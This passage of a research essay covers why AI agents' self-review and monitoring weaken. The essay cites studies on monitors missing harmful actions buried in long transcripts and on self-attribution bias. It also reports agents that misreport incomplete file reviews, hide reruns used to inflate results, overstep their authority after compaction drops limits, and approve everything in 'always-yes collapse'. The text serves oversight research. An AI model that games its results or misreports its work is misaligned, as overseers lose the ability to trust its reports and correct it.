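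The fault may also be in a different part of the context. An agent that reviews each stage right after finishing it has the newest work at the end of its context, where Martin and Roger's models were most likely to catch a problem. A fault from several stages ago will be somewhere in the middle. If context rot affects self-review, it should therefore first make the agent keep missing old faults, and only later make it miss new ones.

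The closest test of this is *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026). A coding agent running GPT-5.4-mini carried out a code audit whose output had to pass 24 checks. It succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of context, but in only 3 of 10 with about 299,000, whether or not the extra text was relevant. If length made no difference, a gap that large would arise about 7% of the time. On a second task, every run succeeded at both lengths.

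Even in the long contexts, the agent covered more than 92% of the requirements, so a few omissions were enough to make a run fail. A final self-check ought to catch such omissions, but the agent succeeded in only 5 of 10 runs when given a general instruction to check its own work, compared with 10 of 10 when given a detailed external checklist. The experiment is small, and it measures the finished work rather than the share of omissions that the self-check caught.

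The work under review can also get worse during a session, so a healthy approval rate can fall too. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine older models artificial tasks in which each step depended on earlier ones. In long runs, accuracy on individual steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, checked all those steps. Its approval rate would fall from about 61% to about 51% because more of the steps were wrong. If the rate stayed at 61%, the reviewer must have started flagging a smaller share of the faulty steps, the sound steps, or both.

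### Reminders, repeated reviews and smaller pieces

Martin and Roger inserted a reminder after every tool call to look for harmful actions. The reminders helped the models catch obvious harmful actions, but not subtle ones with 300,000 tokens of harmless activity on either side. Because the false-alarm rate was only roughly known, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better detection and how much from flagging more readily.

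More reasoning usually helped too, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when the harmless activity came first, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the extra budget. Training has helped less so far. Martin and Roger trained an older model, GPT-4.1, on transcripts with inserted harmful actions, and it improved a lot on very similar cases but not significantly on the harder test.

Reviewing a session at several points worked better the more often the reviews took place, because each one gave the model a chance to see a harmful action while it was still recent. This supports recurring review, with the qualification that Martin and Roger's reviewer judged each transcript separately. It is also expensive. If a session has n equal stages, one final review reads n stages of text, while a full review after every stage reads

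1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

With ten stages, that is 55 stages' worth of text instead of 10.

An alternative that uses less compute is to split the transcript into pieces and read each one once. In a small experiment, GPT-4.1 mini read 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens, both whole and in pieces of 20 messages. The highest score among the pieces counted as the verdict. In three categories of deliberate underperformance, reading in pieces caught about 93%, 86% and 45% of the cases that the model had missed when reading the whole transcript. Neither method caught any of the 70 cases in two other categories.

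More reviews also mean more opportunities for false alarms. If each piece has a false-alarm rate f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n pieces is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At 2% per piece, a sound transcript split into 20 pieces has a 33% chance of being flagged. Keeping that chance at 2% would require a rate of about 0.1% per piece, and a reviewer using so strict a criterion would miss more faults. This problem didn't arise in the small experiment, where all the errors on the pieces were misses, but it could for an agent that checks itself dozens of times a day.

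Reading in pieces can't reveal a fault that appears only when someone compares distant steps. To catch such faults, Yang and colleagues had one model read the whole transcript and write a neutral list of relevant facts, and another judge only the list. For most kinds of violation, the gap between scores for harmful and harmless transcripts stayed above 1.5 points beyond 50,000 tokens, where it had been close to zero. But the researchers wrote a separate fact-finding prompt for each kind of violation, while the ordinary reviewer had only a general instruction to look for concerning behaviour, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing what to look for. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations.

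Qi and colleagues' method goes through a transcript step by step, keeping the current step in full and summarising older steps more heavily. On the long coding tasks, it found the decisive step 24% of the time, against 17% for the best model that read everything at once. Averaged over all their test sets, the gap narrowed to 34% against 31%.

### Context resets and compaction

Developers can also shorten the context of the whole session, either through compaction (a summary) or through a reset (a new agent with a written handover). Anthropic needed resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because compaction alone did not stop it from rushing to finish, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Resets did stop it, but they used more tokens, added delay and required a handover containing everything the next agent needed. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports similar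 behaviour in open models, which answered too early during long searches while still uncertain. A self-reviewer with this habit might stop checking too soon and approve the work.

Opus 4.5 had largely stopped rushing to finish, so Anthropic's engineer could run the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer also replaced the evaluator's check after every sprint with a single check at the end. This suggests that the rushing was a trait of particular models rather than an unavoidable result of long sessions. It is much weaker evidence about reviewing, because the engineer judged finished applications and did not compare hit rates at different session lengths. Opus 4.6 was also among the models that missed more harmful actions in Martin and Roger's long transcripts.

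Compaction can weaken a review even if the model reads perfectly, because a reviewer can only check work against requirements it still has. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules that banned copying the original, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first compaction summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two, even though the prompt asked for lasting constraints. The model wrote each summary from the previous one, and nothing restored a rule once it was lost. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules, and those by Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

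Salle and colleagues saw the same tendency in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the user's requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The problem hardly showed in task scores, where Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with frequent compaction as with rare compaction, because the agents could recover most of what they needed from their files.

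In a self-review late in such a session, the agent could confirm that the program works and approve it without any record of the rule against copying. That review would be weaker than an earlier one even if the agent were no more lenient and no less attentive. However, Salle and colleagues did not test self-reviews, and the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started.

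Keeping the rules in an agent's context is a simple way to reduce violations. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents overstepped their authority in 87% of cases when compaction dropped the limits on what they could do from the context, and in none when the summary kept those limits. For recurring self-review, the software could insert the original requirements with every review request, so that the agent would not have to rely on summaries to preserve them.

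Cutting too much of the history can also do harm. In Mittal's experiments, success fell faster with the number of steps when the models had a shortened history than when they had the full one, which suggests that they needed some of the missing history, and a reviewer may too. OpenClaw's fresh heartbeat sessions, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, are far shorter than the transcripts these reviewers had trouble with, but an agent in a fresh session can catch only the faults that left some trace in the files and tools it can open.

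## Why an agent is lenient toward its own work, and whether training helps

In most of those tests, the reviewer judged another agent's transcript. An agent that reviews itself has a further problem, because language models tend to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) named this effect in *Self-Attribution Bias*. It appears the first time a model rates its work, so it can weaken even the first self-review. Their experiments don't show whether it also makes the fortieth review weaker than the first.

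### The same action in three conversations

Each turn in a conversation with a language model is labelled as the user's or the model's. Khullar and colleagues kept the action the same but changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation, and the model rated it. In the "previous turn" format, it appeared in one of the model's own earlier turns, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the user asked the model to produce something and rate it in the same response.

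The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In one coding task, the models fixed real software problems from SWE-bench, a public collection, and rated their fixes for correctness. In another, the researchers planted comments in the code that encouraged insecure practices and were made to look as if they came from its maintainers. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed this advice, then asked how risky each patch was and whether to approve it. They also set computer-use tasks with phishing emails, fake virus warnings and a simulated company where an assistant could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

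In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared in the conversation as its own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

The coding results show a more serious problem than a general rise in ratings, which a developer could fix by requiring a higher score for approval. Khullar and colleagues ran the software's tests to find out which SWE-bench patches worked, then measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. Their measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a better rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half.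 Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in a previous turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. AUROC fell because ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which brought the two groups closer together. An equal rise for all patches would not have changed it.

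If the two bell curves are equally wide, the formula d′ = √2 × z(AUROC) converts AUROC into the d′ used in the earlier examples. Ratings on a ten-point scale fit that assumption only loosely, so the values in the last two columns are approximate.

| Where GPT-5's patch stood | AUROC | Equivalent d′ | Broken patches caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 | 3.29 | 98% |
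| Previous turn | 0.92 | 1.99 | 76% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 1.73 | 67% |

The model would miss between a quarter and a third of broken patches when reviewing them in the same conversation where it wrote them. If it reviewed the same patches in a fresh conversation, it would miss about one in fifty of the broken ones.

Waiting a turn before asking for the review does not reliably prevent leniency. Agents distinguished correct from incorrect work somewhat better when the work came from the previous turn rather than the same turn, but approvals of insecure patches rose most when the patch came from the previous turn.

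### Telling the model who wrote it

Placing a patch in the model's own turn affected its rating much more than telling the model who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues tested the effect of stated authorship by adding a sentence to the fresh conversation that attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. For a given model, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale.

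It is unclear why the turn matters so much. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an action acts as a kind of commitment to it, and that models trained to behave as coherent agents carry that coherence into their judgments. People similarly keep investing in a failing project because they started it. But this is an analogy, and the experiments don't identify a mechanism inside the models.

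The wording test varied the stated author only in the fresh conversation. It shows that a claim of authorship doesn't create the bias, but leaves open whether an instruction such as "judge this as a stranger's work" would remove the bias when the work appears in the model's own turn. I wouldn't expect such an instruction to help much, given how little the wording mattered elsewhere.

More reasoning didn't reliably help either. When Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the harmfulness of code, the bias neither shrank nor grew consistently. It weakened with longer reasoning in some cases, but they suggest this may not reflect better judgment. The reasoning behind an action is removed before the rating, so the longer that reasoning was, the less the remaining conversation looks like something the model produced.

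### Why ordinary tests hide the bias

Developers usually test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples from people or other models, because they can label the examples once and reuse them. Khullar and colleagues call this off-policy testing, as opposed to on-policy testing, in which a model rates what it has just produced.

Researchers placed GPT-5's patches in Claude Sonnet 4's own turns, as if Claude had written them, and Claude's ratings still had an AUROC of 0.99. In both coding tasks, the average inflation was largest when the same model wrote and rated the work, and often close to zero otherwise. The models seem to recognise their own answers in some way, and the format alone isn't enough to cause the inflation.

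A developer who tested a self-reviewer on stock examples could therefore measure almost perfect separation, use that result to choose a cut-off, and then deploy a reviewer that misses many more faults than it did in the test. This would happen because the test was easier than the real job, not because the reviewer had got worse. Tests with planted faults may also be too easy, since a fault inserted by hand is not quite the model's own work, and a reviewer may catch it more readily than one the model introduced itself.

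Ratings still shifted noticeably in the phishing and virus-warning scenarios, even though the researchers had written all the actions in advance. In essays and general question answering, the effect was weaker and varied across models.

Khullar and colleagues say they did not examine realistic sessions with many turns or the effect of compaction, which is the main gap in the study. Compaction might weaken the bias by removing the text that the model recognises, or preserve it if the summary still reads as an account of the model's own achievements. The study also did not include a second review, so it cannot show whether the bias changes over repeated reviews.

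Copying the action and the relevant part of the transcript into a new conversation before asking for a verdict may reduce this leniency, and it takes little work. But asking in the existing conversation is simpler to build and costs less, because the model can reuse computation it has already done on the earlier text. OpenClaw's heartbeat runs in the agent's main session by default, so if its checklist includes a review of the agent's conduct, the agent will be reviewing its own earlier turns in the same conversation.

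### Preferring one's own text, and failing to correct it

Earlier research found that models favour their own writing when choosing between several texts, a tendency called self-preference. According to Khullar and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own output and linked that ability to self-preference, while Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, since models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them. Self-preference can be harmless, because a strong model that picks its own answer over a weak model's may be right. A difference in quality can't justify self-attribution bias, because the work is the same in every format and only its place in the conversation changes.

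A third effect concerns errors that nobody has asked the model to look for. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, took a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 = 3", and placed the wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The model then carried on from there. If it corrected the user's error but let the identical error stand in its own reply, it must have known enough to correct both. The blind spot is the share of correctable errors lost in this way:

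blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

Tsui measured how much less often models reach the right answer when an error is in their own reply than when the same error comes from the user. This relative drop, called the blind spot, averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models on three sets of problems, which ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, and 28% of the time after the same error in its own reply, would have a blind spot of 65%. All 14 models answer without reasoning at length first. Among commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

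Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Models that reason at length had little or no blind spot, which Tsui explains by their training. Tsui examined about six datasets of good chatbot answers, and the typical answer had no words like "wait" or "however" used to correct a mistake, because the people and programs that produce these answers aim for polish. In two large collections of reasoning transcripts, the typical example had between 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on just 5,306 examples from one of those collections, its blind spot fell by 76%.

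This need not contradict the finding that reasoning doesn't cure self-attribution bias, because the two experiments tested different things. Tsui measured whether a model stops to correct itself without being asked. In a recurring self-review the model is asked, and that request may already have much of the effect of "Wait". Khullar and colleagues' models were also asked, and their verdicts were still too kind. The blind spot probably matters more between reviews, when an error can pass into the next stage of work because nothing has interrupted the model. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a mathematical account of the blind spot, based on how an error propagates from one generation step to the next.

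The 64.5% also comes from errors that Tsui inserted. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and left uncorrected, and presented them as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many the models could have caught, since a model might recognize an error without reporting it. Even so, the result suggests that authorship isn't the only cause. Whatever led a model to make an error may also make the error look right, even when it appears to come from someone else.

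An older result supports this. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had models write several answers to a question and then pick the best. If judging were easier than producing, the chosen answer should have beaten one drawn at random. In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, it was not significantly better. Those models are out of date, and current ones can judge some of their own work, as the baseline AUROC of 0.99 shows. But even when a fresh conversation removes leniency, a model may still lack the ability to judge the work.

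### Reports that leave out what the model did

In a self-review, an agent has to report what it did as well as rate the work it can see. Recent models get these reports wrong in ways that don't look like oversights.

The research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for training language models that would match a recent one devised by people (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both models then reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts include reasoning that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in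 passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length without making clear that they did little or came from existing work.

The models left relevant facts out of their write-ups even though those facts were in their own transcripts, so lack of information can't explain the omission. A person had to check every result by hand. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether the cause was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, and the evidence comes from a handful of runs on a single research task.

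*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) measured something similar on a larger scale. Twelve models reviewed sets of files that contained planted defects, and Tosato compared each final report with the record of which files the agent had opened. This comparison doesn't require guessing the agent's intentions. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left some files unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

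This is literally rubber-stamping, because the verdict covers files the reviewer never opened. It also happened within single tasks, without a long history of approvals that could have made the reviewer less careful. When Tosato required the agents to delegate parts of the work to subagents, they read more of the files, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

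### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

If training produced some of these habits, it might also remove them. The simplest method is to have a model solve problems with known answers, ask it whether each of its solutions is correct, and reward it when its judgment matches the answer key. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes training of this kind. This method needs an answer key, though, and a mathematical proof can't be checked against one, because a proof can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning.

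Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek built a substitute in three stages, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They noticed that their model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws in them, and they wanted the model to be as strict as the verifier.

The verifier was trained first, on a sample of proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or missing details) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). It learned to list the problems in a proof and then give a score, with a larger reward the closer its score came to the mathematicians'. But it could still receive the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and listing a problem that didn't exist.

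The second stage closed the loophole by adding a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's criticisms. Mathematicians graded some of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned from those grades to judge whether the stated problems existed and justified the score. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing a problem now reduced its reward. The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before.

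In the third stage, the model that writes proofs had to follow each one with a written self-analysis and a score for its own work. The verifier scored the proof, giving s, and the model's self-analysis contained its own score, s′. Provided that the response had the right format, the reward was

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where m is the grade for the quality of the self-analysis. The table shows the most that a response can earn, with m at its maximum of 1.

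| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and nothing if it rates it as correct. It can get a higher reward by finding and fixing the flaws before it finishes, which is the behaviour Shao and colleagues wanted.

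The table also shows that this training rewards the model for agreeing with the verifier, even when the verifier is wrong. If the verifier misses a real flaw and gives the proof a 1, the model earns 1.00 for calling the proof perfect and only 0.76 for reporting the flaw with a score of 0. Shao and colleagues tried to keep the verifier ahead of the model by having it analyse difficult new proofs many times, checking its criticisms, and training it on the results.

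The method did produce a useful self-reviewer. On 31 problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the model revised its proofs until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit on attempts. The final proofs improved as that limit rose from one to eight, and the proofs the model scored highest were clearly better than average. The judge was the same verifier that had supplied the reward, so it could not reveal faults that both the verifier and the model miss. However, human experts confirmed that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad in a separate search that used much more computation.

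### Confessions

This approach suits mathematics because whether an argument has a fault doesn't depend on who reviews it. An agent's conduct is harder to grade, and a model may have good reason to hide misconduct if admitting it would lower its score. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., OpenAI, 2025) addresses that incentive. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession, which is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task. A model that took a shortcut keeps whatever reward its main answer earned, and earns more by admitting the shortcut than by denying it.

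The confessions had low false-negative rates, so the model seldom misbehaved without admitting it. That is a good sign, but the false-alarm rate matters too, because a model that confessed to everything would also have no false negatives. Confessions also seem better suited to faults that leave evidence in the model's own transcript, such as Fable 5's reruns and the unread files in Tosato's test, than to bugs the model never noticed, which even an honest model can't disclose.

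A related method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, trained models to admit factual mistakes in simple question answering. Afterward, the models were also more likely to admit to hidden objectives in quite different tests. *Split Personality Training* trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model does its main work, so this training can't change how the model does that work.

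A confession's format suggests that it is still exposed to self-attribution bias, because the model writes it in the same conversation, right after the answer it concerns. Khullar and colleagues mention confessions as a technique that implies authorship in this way. DeepSeekMath-V2's self-analysis has an even more exposed format, because the model writes it in the same response as the proof. That format had the lowest AUROC in the coding test. Switching on an adapter doesn't by itself move the earlier answer into a fresh conversation.

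On the other hand, these methods train directly against the bias, because they reward the model for being accurate about its own work in the same format where the bias appears. The ten models that Khullar and colleagues tested had presumably had little training of this kind. I think the training probably removes part of the bias. We can't tell how much is left from a low false-negative rate or a better proof, because neither measures what the same model would have found in a fresh conversation. To find out, someone would have to repeat the comparison of the three formats on a model with this training.

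The format used in training may also matter. *FABSVer* (2026), on self-checking in mathematics, notes that some researchers train a model to verify its answer in a standalone request, and others in a follow-up within the same conversation. A model trained only on standalone requests has had no practice judging its own earlier turn without favoring it, so the benefit might not carry over if a developer deployed it with follow-up questions.

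### Whether the benefit lasts

A recurring review needs a reviewer that stays useful over many rounds. A confession follows a single answer, so a good result there doesn't show whether the reviewer would stay useful. DeepSeekMath-V2 made only eight attempts, and Shao and colleagues tracked the quality of its proofs, not the hit rate of its self-analyses. A later study of mathematics went further.

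In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) ran loops of up to 20 rounds in which one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote a solution and another copy accepted it or sent it back with comments. Without special training, the verifier's scores rose from round to round while the share of correct solutions stalled.

The untrained verifier had the same weights and instructions in the last round as in the first. Its scores rose because the solutions were revised in response to its comments, which made them more acceptable to it but not more correct. The loop also stops at the first acceptance, so each round gives a wrong solution another chance to be accepted. If that chance is 10% per round and the rounds are independent, the chance of acceptance within 20 rounds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

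Wu and Raghunathan's remedy uses the fact that faults are easier to find with a correct solution at hand. They had the verifier judge and criticise solutions without a reference solution, and trained it to respond more as the same model would if it could see the reference. With this verifier, accuracy kept rising for more than 20 rounds. On hard problems, 27.4% of the final solutions were correct, compared with 20.6% with the untrained verifier. On the hardest science questions, accuracy improved from 2.1% to 21.0%. When both verifiers accepted the same number of solutions, those accepted by the trained verifier were three to five times as likely to be correct.

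They also tried a version of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, using GPT-5.2 because they had no access to the original, and it had little effect. This isn't a fair test of the original, which was trained on human experts' grades and worked with a far larger model. But it suggests that adding a second checker isn't enough unless the checker is good at that specific job.

This is the best evidence so far that training can make a model's checks of its own solutions stay reliable over many rounds, but it only partly applies to the heartbeat. In each round, Wu and Raghunathan gave the verifier only the problem and the latest solution, so they had in effect already taken the precaution of starting a fresh conversation. The verifier never saw its earlier verdicts, and the solution never appeared as a message it had written. All the rounds also concerned one problem with a definite answer, whereas an agent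 that checks itself for weeks handles many different, vaguer matters.

Training can also make a reviewer worse if a developer uses the reviewer's own verdicts as the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model from the company Cohere this way. The model answered requests, checked its answers against a list of requirements, and received a higher reward the more requirements it marked as met. It could raise that reward by writing better answers or by grading them more leniently, and the training did not distinguish between the two. By step 400, its score on an independent test of instruction following had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves nearly every item whether or not the answer satisfies it.

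Here the reviewer does get weaker over time, clearly because it changes as the model trains. When Dash and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model as the judge instead, the score was 73.8% after 200 steps, so the answers neither improved nor collapsed. To stabilise the version that judges itself, they mixed in examples with known correct verdicts, added recent answers on which repeated checks had largely agreed, and penalised "yes" votes on answers that had failed overall. The best combination raised the score to 77.0%, still well short of the 84% to 85% that the same model reached with larger outside models as judges. They trained the stabilised versions for only 100 steps, a quarter of the length of the run that collapsed, so the safeguards haven't been tested over a run that long.

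## What repeated rounds of critique change in the same piece of work

A model that repeatedly criticises the same draft usually finds less each time, either because the early rounds removed the faults or because it keeps agreeing with itself.

### Second thoughts that mostly agree with the first

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they give a final answer, and they often keep checking an answer after they reach it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. They had another model mark every point where a solution arrived at an answer, and people who checked a sample accepted 94% of the marks. They counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection.

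Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong, and in most cases under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% approval rate includes work that deserved to pass, so the share of wrong answers that reflection corrects is more informative. When Kang and colleagues stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, at about its first answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. About 19% of its early answers were therefore wrong, and further reflection corrected about a fifth of them on net.

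They also tried to teach correction directly by training two small models on worked solutions, varying the share that contained a successful correction from none to all. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next answer was right stayed between about 4% and 6%, whatever that share was.

These were 2025 models working on problems with definite answers. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) more recently tested five open models and added graduate-level science questions. When the first solution was wrong, later ones in the same chain of thought were right only about 1% to 8% of the time. In all ten combinations of model and test, later solutions went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. That seems to conflict with the small net gains Kang and colleagues found, perhaps because they scored the model's final answer, and a model can return to its first answer after reaching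 a wrong one.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how a reviewer gets weaker during a single run, which is rare in this literature. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reflected 62.5% less often in its last solution than in its first, and its reflections became shallower and more often broke off early. The researchers then inserted messages telling the model that it had made an error. The model fixed the error 67.1% of the time during its first solution, but less than 5% of the time during later ones. In those later solutions, it mostly made what the researchers call fake corrections (64.2%), rewording the text but continuing with the same faulty reasoning, or refused to change anything (31.1%).

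All the errors in that test came from early in the run, so by the time of the later messages, the model had already built a lot on the faulty text. The drop may therefore reflect the difficulty of undoing old work more than growing leniency. An agent that has built nine more stages on a faulty first stage would face the same difficulty.

Training a system to reflect can limit how often revision spoils correct drafts. *REIN* (2026) describes a system trained to reflect and to decline to answer when unsure. It repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). For some of the remaining wrong drafts, it declined to answer. GPT-4o, an older model, often didn't start reflecting at all. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) reports that it could reflect up to ten times but accepted its initial answer in over 85% of cases on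 every set of questions.

Telling a model that its work has failed may not lead it to fix the specific fault. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions that have a tempting wrong answer and don't copy known test items. When automatic judges rejected a question, the model had to explain the failure and was shown its own advice when it tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but in 97 of 120 failures with a recorded cause, the model repeated the same kind of mistake. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that much of the gain came from having another try, since a new question can be valid by chance even if the critique didn't help.

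### Edits that shrink

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of each edit, because prose has no single answer to confirm or overturn. They had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each, showing it only the title and the latest version each time. They counted the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the next, then divided by the length of the longer version. The result, Δₜ, is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the two versions have nothing in common. The first revision is t = 0.

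The average edit shrank along a curve of the form

Δₜ ≈ A × e^(−kt) + c

where A sets the size of the first edit, k the speed of the decline and c the floor it settles on. At the model's default randomness, the best fit had A = 0.0585, k = 0.923 and c = 0.0070. On that curve, the first revision changes about 6.6% of the text, the second 3.0% and the fourth 1.1%, and later ones hover around 0.7%. The part above the floor shrinks by about 60% each round, because e^(−0.923) is about 0.40. With the randomness turned down to zero, every abstract reached a version that GPT-5.5 returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. A smaller set of 15 abstracts from 2020 behaved similarly.

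Wu and colleagues call this "textual relaxation", by analogy with a physical system settling into equilibrium. GPT-5.5 never saw its earlier edits, so a growing record of approvals can't explain why it stopped making changes. Its instructions to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing are part of the explanation.

The final versions may well have been better. A Gemini model compared the original, the first revision and the tenth revision of ten of the abstracts, and rated the tenth best every time. But a model judge may favor the same kind of prose as GPT-5.5. The abstracts also had no planted errors, so the experiment measures how soon GPT-5.5 runs out of changes to make but not how many faults it leaves.

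In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) compared edit size with correctness in a small study of three inexpensive models, using 144 sequences of ten rounds each. In the half that ran unaided, the average edit shrank by 55% between the early and late rounds. Accuracy on arithmetic and coding tasks stayed level or slipped. The other half included one outside check at round three, such as a single calculation or a factual lookup, and the edits just after it were 28% larger than those just before. The larger edits don't show that accuracy improved, since any new information would give a model something to write about.

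### A task where revision kept helping

Repeated critique can work much better when the work gives the reviewer something definite to check. In *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes* (Huang, Nezafati and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, read 217 descriptions of colorectal cancer specimens and filled in 12 fields. Eight were categories, such as tumour site, and four were measurements. The model then reviewed its entries for up to 16 rounds. In each round it could see its previous entries, and it checked for conflicts between the fields, the source text and retrieved medical guidelines.

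Over about ten rounds of revision, the average F1 score for the categories rose from 0.828 to 0.911, and the share of correct measurements rose from 80.6% to 89.5%. F1 combines how many of the model's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds. After round ten, the entries for 193 reports had stopped changing, while those for the other 24 kept switching one or two fields between two values. The extra rounds didn't improve the average F1 score, which moved between 0.911 and 0.906.

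In one report, the model recorded a dimension of the tumour as its distance from the edge of the removed tissue. That made a second measurement wrong too, and a later review corrected both. Linked fields make such errors easier to catch because an error in one can produce a contradiction in another. Some of the improvement may also have come from seeing all the fields together, since the model was first asked about them one at a time. That benefit would come with the first review and wouldn't require all ten.

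Huang and colleagues found gains on two other tasks. GPT-5.1's accuracy in identifying a staining pattern in 200 bone-cancer reports rose from 87.0% to 92.7%, and its answers settled by round three. Llama's accuracy in identifying tumour stage in 100 lung-cancer reports rose from 68.0% to 83.3% over 15 rounds.

Some mistakes remained after every round. In one case, the model placed a tumour in the wrong section of the colon, although the measurements in the text indicated a different one, and no later review changed the entry. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak grasp of anatomy, which affected both the first reading and the reviews.

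### What a quiet round can mean

A round of critique that raises no objections is weak evidence that no errors remain. In the colorectal reports, accuracy on measurements had levelled off after round three, but about one in ten measurements was still wrong.

A simple model shows how this can happen. It is an illustration and doesn't come from data. Suppose that this reviewer can never see a share b of the faults in a draft, and that in each round it has a chance q of catching each of the others. Suppose also that it fixes every fault it catches and adds no new ones. The share of faults left after k rounds is then

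r(k) = b + (1 − b)(1 − q)^k

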